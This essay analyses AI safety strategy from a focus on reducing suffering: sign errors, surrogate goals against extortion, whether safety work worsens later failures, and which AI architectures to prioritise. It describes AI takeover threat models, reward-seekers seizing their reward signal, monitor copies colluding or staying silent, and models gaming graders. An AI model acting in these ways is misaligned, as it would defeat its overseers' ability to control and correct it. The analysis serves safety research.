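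Yudkowsky recommends making an early AI a *Task AGI*, a general AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids side effects its operators haven't approved. Its designers wouldn't give it a full description of human values. If it learns from labeled examples, the people labeling them should use the same label for death and for everything worse than death.

In the example above, this means giving both death and torment a score of −10. A reversed AI would then have no reason to prefer torment to death. But suppose a correctly working AI must choose between certain death and a coin toss between torment and ordinary life. Under the original scores, the coin toss is worth −500, so the AI chooses death. Under the merged scores, the coin toss is worth −5, so the AI accepts a 50 percent chance of torment.

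One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that such an AI wouldn't care whether it chose an existential catastrophe or a hyperexistential one. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. A Task AGI would rarely have to make such choices alone if it described the consequences to its operators and let them decide. But this would leave more power with the operators, which is a risk if they are cruel.

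Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that state with being in pain. Using one label for everything worse than death hides only part of this information. The AI would still learn that pain is bad, and a capable one might infer that extreme pain can be worse than death. Yudkowsky acknowledges that simple errors might still lead such an AI to the true V. His method would only make those errors less likely.

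### Whether language models can meet this standard

Today's language models cannot meet the strict standard, because the human writing they are trained on describes torture, terror and despair in detail. Removing those descriptions would take out much of history, medicine and literature, and a capable model might still infer what was missing.

But a model can know about torture without wanting it, just as novelists imagine terrible things without doing them. A weaker standard would require that no small change could turn a model's knowledge of cruelty into a goal. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier are discouraging even by this standard, since quite small changes made some models malicious. But developers could measure how large a change it takes to make a model cruel, and prefer training methods that make the required change larger.

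The 2019 sign error suggests that a model may learn to rank bad outcomes even when the raters don't rank them. The raters picked the best of four texts each time and never ranked the other three, yet the reward model learned to score sexually explicit text very low, presumably because the raters almost never picked it. Giving every unacceptable text the same fixed score might work better, but a model could still learn differences that nobody labelled.

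People give language models instructions in ordinary words, so leaving out "not" can now cause a sign error. A model that understands people well should usually guess what they meant. For instructions with large consequences, developers could also have a separate model check whether the wording means the opposite of what its author seems to want.

### Redirecting threats

Surrogate goals give rivals something harmless to threaten instead of people. They would protect any AI that cares about suffering, so they could lower both N and C. Baumann's essay lists several conditions for them to work.

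The surrogate goal shouldn't distract the AI from its real work, so Baumann chose something as rare as a platinum sphere of an exact size. He also considers a dormant goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, but the AI would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

The surrogate must also be separate from the real goal. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate for survival, because a death threat would target both. Even if the surrogate is the sphere, a rival might add pressure by threatening to make one and also to kill people. Baumann suggests that the AI should dislike larger spheres more, so that a rival could add pressure by threatening a larger one instead.

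The decoy should be about as attractive to threaten as the real goal. If it is easier to threaten, the AI will face more extortion. If it is harder, rivals may keep threatening people or punish builders for making extortion less profitable. This balance is difficult to keep because costs change. For example, cheaper platinum would make the sphere easier to threaten.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that secret information can upset the balance too. In the earlier example, Alice threatened to spend $100 on adverts against Bob's business. Suppose Bob's agent cares as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. If Alice secretly owns an advertising company and can run the adverts for $20, she will still threaten to run them. Bob could make his agent respond just as strongly to threats to burn $20, but this would make extortion cheaper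 for everyone else.

Rivals also have to believe the AI cares about its surrogate goal. They usually learn an agent's values by watching what it does, but an AI that devotes no resources to its surrogate goal gives them no such evidence. Baumann hopes people will build advanced AIs whose goals others can inspect. A rival that thinks the surrogate goal is a bluff will threaten people as it would have anyway, so a failed surrogate goal need not make things worse.

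Surrogate goals are also harder for groups to use, because a threat to kill one person frightens the whole family. If each relative's AI had a different surrogate goal, a threat to make one sphere would influence only one AI, so an extortionist might still prefer the death threat. The AIs would need surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their real goals, and Baumann doesn't know how they would coordinate this.

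Oesterheld and colleagues tested some of these conditions in agents based on language models. They estimated how often an agent gave in to an ordinary threat before the change and to the decoy threat afterwards, then squared the difference and averaged the squares across scenarios. If an agent gave in 60 percent of the time before and 50 percent afterwards, the squared difference would be 0.01. They also checked whether the agents ignored pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. They used another 1,216 scenarios to test whether the agents started preventing people from burning money when nobody had made a threat.

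A more basic problem appeared in early trials, where some models never gave in to any threat and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write detailed instructions to get varied and reasonably sensible behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so we can't assume the results hold for current models.

They also chose a version in which the agent cares equally about the real goal and the decoy, so a rival has no particular reason to threaten the decoy. A rival would have a reason if the agent were slightly less willing to give in to threats against the real goal. But if a rival threatened the real goal anyway, the agent would be more likely to refuse, and the rival might carry out the threat.

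### Whether safety work makes later failures worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) give a different reason to think safety measures could do harm. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip, but she would only climb higher and fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse.

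Cappelen and colleagues present their argument about AI as a puzzle with four premises. A safety failure will happen. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect things to go. Safety measures delay the failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it fails. And we shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide AI safety, and they ask readers to decide which premise to give up.

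The argument depends heavily on the certainty of failure. Suppose a measure changes the probability of failure from p to p′ and the damage from D to D′. It reduces expected damage if

p′ × D′ < p × D.

If failure is certain with or without the measure, any increase in the damage from failure is a loss. If the measure halves the probability of failure, it helps as long as that damage less than doubles.

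Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough, because it relies on fallible programmers, regulators and shutdown devices and requires increasing precision, which causing damage doesn't. They add that even if safety and danger stayed in balance on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if the danger lasts indefinitely, but they don't rule out safety work greatly reducing the probability of failure while people are building the first superintelligence.

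Focusing on the first failure can also mislead. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it also saves 2,000 lives. They agree that we should save the village, but doubt that AI disasters are as independent as these attacks, because an early, smaller disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. An AI that seems safe might also attract more money and bring the catastrophe sooner.

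Fail-safe measures belong to what they call mitigation, which limits the damage of a failure. They accept ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to release, but they doubt that mitigation could prevent a final catastrophe. They also warn that it could spread out the times at which failures happen. Suppose damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails. If failure is certain to happen in year 5, the damage is 25 units. If failure is equally likely in years 1 and 9, the average year is still 5, but the expected damage is 41 units.

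They concede that handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so the handles might be a good idea even if she climbed higher. An AI without a full description of human values would have a similar advantage if it were also easier to control, because a sign error would do less harm at any given level of power.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Cappelen and colleagues conceded that his own alignment methods were vulnerable to their argument, but added that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising methods. Another objected that many people, including Yudkowsky, want a pause or halt in AI development as the main safety measure. A halt would keep the climber at her current height, so the premise that safety measures lead to a higher fall would not apply.

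The argument concerns how powerful an AI is when it fails, whereas the worry about near misses concerns its goals. An AI that failed later could be more powerful without having goals any closer to human ones. But both problems can occur together if alignment work makes companies confident enough to build a stronger AI and leaves that AI's goals almost right.

Cappelen and colleagues note that the climber's risk has a natural limit, because once a fall would be fatal, climbing higher makes it no worse. Extinction is a similar limit for someone who cares only about human survival. But they point out that an AI might also torture people forever. The argument therefore applies to a much wider range of AI power for someone who cares about suffering.

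### Reasons to cooperate with alignment researchers

Someone who thinks near misses are the worst outcome might be tempted to obstruct alignment research. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that avoids a conflict between value systems, so that everyone has a reason to support it. This could be work that lowers the risk of extinction, the risk of astronomical suffering, or both, without raising either.

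Sotala and Gloor also count general alignment work as a way to reduce astronomical suffering, since most people don't want such suffering and an AI that shared their values should try to prevent it. They argue that arms races make alignment harder and give people with different values less chance to shape the future, so preventing races helps with both extinction and suffering. This is a reasonable case for cooperation, but it relies on alignment succeeding and doesn't address the worry about near misses.

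Other people's values are also a reason to cooperate. Tomasik points out that alignment has major benefits for many value systems, because without it nobody would use the universe's resources to create happiness. Gloor thinks almost everyone would find fail-safe measures good or at worst unobjectionable. Some measures need care, such as the backup goal that leaves an empty universe, but few people would object to checking for sign errors.

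Both sides can also gain from compromise. A small group focused on suffering could achieve little by fighting a much larger field, but alignment researchers could easily add many safeguards. In return, the group could support the field's other work. Gloor suggests funding the AI safety projects with the best values or the best approach to cooperation.

Moral uncertainty is a weaker reason than it may seem. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that happiness and suffering count equally and 10 percent confident that suffering counts 1,000 times as much. Their average weight for suffering is about 101, and controlled AI is still the best outcome in the earlier example. If the percentages are reversed, the average is about 900 and uncontrolled AI is best. Averaging therefore gives an extreme view a lot of influence even when someone mostly rejects it. A method that gave each moral view a fixed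 share of influence would favour compromise more.

### Current research

Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* prioritised relationships with the AI safety community, leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes, because many promising ways to reduce risks of astronomical suffering depend on them. The organisation wanted to be known by the end of 2025 as a leader in one relevant area of experimental research on language models. It also started a "strategic readiness" programme to study when and how interventions reliably reduce these risks.

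In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a year of transition. Jesse Clifton, who worked on the surrogate-goal experiments, stepped down as executive director in January. The organisation still focuses on reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems.

For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to expand and to keep a year of reserves. It planned to hire one to three experimental researchers for its work on model personas, one researcher for strategic readiness, and a community coordinator. It also planned to pay for experiments that need a lot of computing power.

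Most of this work doesn't require knowing whether near misses or uncontrolled AIs are worse. Preventing a sadistic persona makes either kind of failure milder, and better bargaining reduces the harm from threats. The main exception would be a training method that made a model less cruel by bringing all its values closer to human ones, because it would also make near misses more likely. None of the planned posts is specifically for backup goals or harmless test goals, which Gloor proposed in 2016.

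## Choosing which AI architectures to work on

Many safety techniques suit only some kinds of AI. For example, researchers can read the reasoning that a language model writes down, but a brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces how a brain works) would think without writing anything. After choosing a kind of safety work, researchers therefore still have to choose an architecture to apply it to. In 2016, Gloor proposed two rules for making this choice. One favours the architecture most likely to produce superintelligence, and the other favours the architecture whose failures would be worst.

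### The case for the likeliest architecture

Gloor's argument for the first rule has five steps:

1. Architectures differ in how likely they are to produce superintelligence and in how easily people can control the resulting AI's goals.
2. Conventional safety work needs control to succeed. An architecture that is likely to produce superintelligence but hard to control is therefore probably a dead end for it.
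3. Work on reducing suffering needs only enough control to avoid the outcomes with the most suffering.
4. If uncontrolled AI is worse in expectation than "(nearly-)controlled" AI, even partial control helps.
5. People who want to reduce suffering can therefore worry less about controllability and work on the architecture most likely to produce superintelligence.

Step 2 no longer describes much of the field. Many conventional safety researchers work on language models because companies are building them, whether or not they are easy to control. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith expects the motives of such models to stay strange in important ways, but he thinks people may be able to make them follow instructions safely. So Gloor's advice and the conventional advice now both favor working on much the same systems.

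Step 4 has a less obvious weakness. The comparison with "(nearly-)controlled" AI depends on how many close attempts succeed completely. In the earlier example with N at 300, more than 74 percent had to succeed. But if an architecture is hard to control, few attempts will succeed, almost by definition. For those architectures, the argument works only if near misses are less bad than uncontrolled AI, and nobody has shown that they are.

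### If near misses are worse

Suppose one architecture is hard to control and another is easier. On the hard one, a research project moves 10 percentage points of probability from uncontrolled to nearly controlled AI, but only 1 point from nearly controlled to controlled. On the easier one, the same effort moves 5 points and 10 points. With U at 210 and C at 178.2, as before, expected suffering changes by these amounts in the futures where the architecture comes first:

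| Average near miss (N) | Hard to control | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −5.7 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | +70.8 | −42.7 |

If near misses are mild, it is better to work on the hard architecture, as Gloor concluded. If they are severe, the same project does great harm on that architecture, and the effort should go to one where full control is achievable.

N can also differ between architectures, so someone who thinks near misses are usually terrible could still aim for partial control of an architecture whose near misses are mild. The table covers only work that moves probability between classes. It leaves out checks for sign errors, which would help on either architecture and do the most good on whichever comes first.

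### Why the likeliest may not be the best place to work

Step 5 also leaves out how much a person can achieve by working on each architecture. If one architecture has a 90 percent chance of coming first and another has 10 percent, working on the second is still better if the same effort there prevents more than nine times as large a share of the suffering. Gloor's third step lowers the standard for safety work, but he still requires enough control to "predictably avoid" the worst outcomes, and an architecture could be too opaque even for that.

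Crowding matters for a similar reason. The first researchers in a field usually find the easiest improvements. If the benefit of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there, a newcomer achieves 50 times as much in a field of 20 as in a field of 1,000. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting neighbouring areas. These people are trying to build emulations, and presumably far fewer work on keeping an emulation's goals safe. But easy improvements in safety may not exist while nobody knows what a working emulation would look like.

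Timing is a reason to work on the most likely architecture if it is also expected to arrive first. Safety work on an AI that arrives in five years has to happen now, while work on one that arrives in thirty can wait until people understand it better. Some results also apply to more than one architecture. A way to detect reward-seeking could help with any system that learns from rewards, whereas research on the characters that language models imitate would probably be useless for an AI that wasn't trained on human writing.

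### Reward-seekers as satiable agents

Gloor's second rule is to work out what kind of uncontrolled AI each architecture would produce and concentrate on the worst. His main example was reinforcement learning. After DeepMind's successes, he thought it fairly likely that the first superintelligence would have a reinforcement learner in overall charge. A pure reinforcement learner has goals about its reward signal rather than the state of the world, so it may try to seize the signal and set it permanently to the maximum. A clever one might wait until it had taken over. It would then resemble the paperclip protector, with almost no competing uses for its resources to limit its research and simulations. Gloor suggested making such systems safe to interrupt and finding better ways to give them values.

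More recent work splits this example into several cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that reinforcement learning could produce because each of them earns high marks in training. One AI might want a high reward for the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting less:

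Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. A third AI might want to influence how the deployed system behaves, and would give up reward to keep that influence.

All three could need few resources to satisfy at first, but they have different reasons to expand. An AI that wants a high score on a coding task due this afternoon gains nothing from acquiring another galaxy. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as one now, so an AI that actually discounted future reward this way would devote few resources to protecting its reward signal for a billion years. Gloor's worry applies to reward-seekers with a long horizon. Redwood Research thinks the length of the episode, as the AI understands it, is a key question for takeover risk, because an AI that regards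 its whole deployment as one episode has far more opportunity to gain from taking over. Influence-seekers are closer to Gloor's protector because they always have something to protect.

Training could also turn a reward-seeker into a more worrying kind of AI. Developers can offer a model control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A simple reward-seeker that believed the offer should take it. But if developers keep training against what these tests reveal, they may end up with an influence-seeker, or with an AI that behaves well only to serve a separate long-term goal. Either would be harder to notice, and by Gloor's reasoning, the influence-seeker could also cause more suffering than the reward-seeker it replaced.

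### Paying an AI what it wants

People may be able to satisfy a satiable goal, an advantage that Gloor mentioned only in passing. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI the rewards it wants as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. To set the payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. If the AI had only cheap preferences and was 90 percent confident that its developers would keep their word, it should try to seize control only if it thought its chance of success was above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 percent.

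Redwood Research thinks this could work for early systems but not indefinitely, because a vastly superhuman AI might be almost certain of success. It is also difficult to find out what an AI wants. When the author tried a simple version on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences.

For someone focused on suffering, a satiable goal could therefore help by making an AI less likely to take over, but could also make the outcome worse if it did. If the factor of eleven from the earlier model of protectors and maximizers were right, satiable goals would lower expected suffering only if they made a takeover less than one-eleventh as likely. Because that figure is fragile, it justifies studying the trade-off but not preferring ambitious AIs.

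Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* raises the same difficulty. It proposes giving a model a fairly safe motive before reinforcement learning, so that flaws in the reward strengthen that motive instead of a dangerous one, much as a spillway carries excess water around a dam. Developers would later neutralise the motive by satisfying it. This is a fail-safe measure for today's models, but it deliberately installs a goal that takes little to satisfy. The spillway motive would avoid most of Gloor's objection if it concerned only the current task, but not if it concerned scores for the rest of time.

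### Language models and automatic rewards

Besides reinforcement learning, Gloor's list of architectures included brain-inspired AI and "proof-based seed AI", programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove the change is an improvement. It did not include language models, which developers first train to predict human writing and then train with reinforcement learning to shape their behavior. The two stages make different failures likely.

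Carlsmith argues that the first stage matters because a model needs concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, before training settles its motives. Evolution could not have aimed humans directly at spreading their genes, because for most of history no human had that concept. He also observes that when current models misbehave, their reasons are usually ones people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a character. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for the sake of a strange long-term goal. But he thinks it quite plausible that the underlying motives are alien anyway, and a model can understand honesty without caring about it. (He was about to take a job at Anthropic when he wrote this.)

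Training on human writing therefore makes near misses more likely than training only on a score would. It also exposes the model to the malicious characters that emergent misalignment can bring out. If a model trained mostly on text took over, its goals might be recognisably human but wrong. Confidence in this should be low, because the evidence comes from the behaviour of systems that cannot take over.

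Agents that learn mainly from automatic rewards, such as points for code that passes its tests, are more likely to end up uncontrolled. Their reward doesn't measure what people value beyond the task, and OpenAI's o3 became much more inclined to follow its grader as this kind of training went on. The claim deserves moderate confidence for coding agents and less for anything else. There is no sharp boundary between these agents and ordinary language models, because developers apply automatic rewards to models already trained on internet text, and only the proportion of each kind of training varies.

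A design choice within one architecture may matter more than the choice between architectures. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that people trust to pursue its own picture of a good future from an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. The first kind needs almost perfect values, because it will optimise everything it controls for those values, including any errors in them. The second can have quite strange motives as long as they lead it to reject takeover when it gets the chance. MisconfiguredMinds depends on an AI of the first kind. If companies build only the second, near misses on a cosmic scale become less likely, although Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful strategy that its rules don't forbid.

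### Systems of many agents

Gloor's classes assume one AI with one set of goals. A company might instead run thousands of copies of a model, with some checking the others' work, and each copy might seek only its own reward. Redwood Research expects this kind of monitoring to help for a while, because a monitor that seeks reward for catching misbehaviour has no reason to protect another copy, even one with identical weights. The protection fails once attacks become too subtle for humans to confirm a report, or if the monitored copy persuades the monitor that it will be rewarded after a takeover. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent from the start, because reporting another copy could get them both withdrawn.

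If such a system took over, "uncontrolled" would usually be the better label, since nobody would have intended the combined result. But this is very uncertain, because the outcome would depend on both what each agent wanted and how the agents bargained. Mixed systems are the most worrying for suffering, because a population with both near misses and indifferent agents would contain targets for extortion and agents willing to carry out the threats.

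### Brain emulation and brain-like AI

Gloor's other example was a future in which brain emulation arrives before other kinds of advanced AI. Neuroscience would then be so advanced that any AI people built afterwards would probably copy features of the brain. That AI would be more likely to have human-like values, so bad human values and near misses would both be possible.

Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the causes inside a brain as well as its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. To build an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring and turn both into a working model.

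Mapping the wiring has progressed fastest. It cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Recording activity is harder, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no method that has recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

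Claims that flies already live in computers are premature. After the new map came out, people posted videos of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual fly's creator had trained it so heavily on one song that it barely used what it saw. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out the exact strength and delay of each. Eon Systems has made a more serious claim. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company says it connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, but it had not released the part that links the two.

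In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how his team attached the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained a network to translate between them. The result walked very realistically but taught them nothing about either animal. An emulated human could likewise act normally for the wrong reasons, so its behaviour would not show whether it was content.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with an error of 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post written with an AI model's help, forecasts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. If those dates are right, a human emulation is very unlikely to come first.

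If one did, its failures would probably be near misses. According to the forum post, the hardest part to get right is the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. Antidepressants and lack of sleep act on the same processes and alter emotion and memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person after years on some drug, with a different personality and less control over their feelings. This is close to Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds. Anyone who copied the emulation would also copy the fault. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so there would be no original person to compare them with.

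The first emulations would be rare because each would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, according to the forum post. A later civilisation with far more computing power would not face that limit, and if it used emulations as workers, there would be less doubt about whether they could suffer. An accurate emulation might also belong to someone cruel, and the AI would then be controlled in Gloor's sense but still terrible.

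AI that borrows the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain is harder to classify. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes offers a plan for such systems and says he doesn't know whether the resulting future would be much better than today's world or a universe of paperclips. These systems also learn from rewards, and they could fail as near misses if builders gave them something like human social instincts, or as reward-seekers if they didn't.

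### An illustrative ranking

Both of Gloor's rules fit into one product, together with the tractability and crowding that they leave out:

priority = P × S × e

P is the probability that the architecture comes first and fails, S is the suffering if it does, and e is the share of that suffering that one unit of effort averts. Suppose language models have a 90 percent chance of coming first and failing and would cause 200 units, and that a year of one researcher's work averts a thousandth of the total. For brain emulation, suppose the chance is 2 percent, the suffering is 1,000 units because near misses are more common, and a year's work averts five thousandths because so few people have tried:

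- language models: 0.9 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.18
- brain emulation: 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 0.10

Language models come out ahead, but doubling or halving any one of several inputs reverses the order:

| Change | Language models | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation's chance of coming first and failing is 4 percent | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| A failed emulation causes 2,000 units | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| A failed language model causes 100 units | 0.09 | 0.10 |
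| Crowding halves the effect of work on language models | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If the 90 percent is right and each of the other five inputs has an independent error of about a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), work on language models has only about a 65 percent chance of being the better choice. The uncertainty about S is far greater than a factor of two.

S is also an average over different failures. The 200 units for language models could come from a mix in which 90% of failures are reward-seekers that cause 100 units each and 10% are near misses that cause 1,100 each. If 30% were near misses, the average would be 400 and the priority would double to 0.36.

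Choosing the right work matters more when the priority is higher, because e can be negative. Suppose a year of alignment research turned one failure in 1,000 from a reward-seeker into a near miss and had no other effect. Each failure would then cause one more unit of suffering on average, so expected suffering would rise by 0.9 units, five times the benefit in the original example. For language models, getting the sign of e right matters more than any of the changes in the table.

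### Avoiding faster AI development

Gloor made all of this conditional on safety work on an architecture not speeding up AI development, either in general or in the unsafe and hard-to-control approaches it addresses. A small effect is enough to cancel the benefit. If the year of work on emulation raised the chance of a failed emulation from 2 percent to 2.01 percent, it would add 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1 units, as much as the work was supposed to prevent. If those failed emulations only replaced failed language models, the work would add 0.08 units and leave a benefit of 0.02.

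The condition is hard to meet with language models, because making a model more reliable often makes it more useful. Redwood Research hopes that an AI with satisfied preferences would stop gaming its scores and do better work on problems that humans can't check. Redwood wants that work for safety research, but a company could use the same improvement to build the next model sooner.

Opinions differ on whole brain emulation research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a $100 million investment in the field would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That figure comes from an appendix, and the author says an AI model wrote most of the appendices. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research does more harm than good, even though its author regards an emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense".

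The condition is stricter in a small field because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, any one member can change the field's direction, which includes its speed. A safety researcher who joined could speed the field up less by studying how to recognise distress in an emulated animal than by helping to map the next brain.
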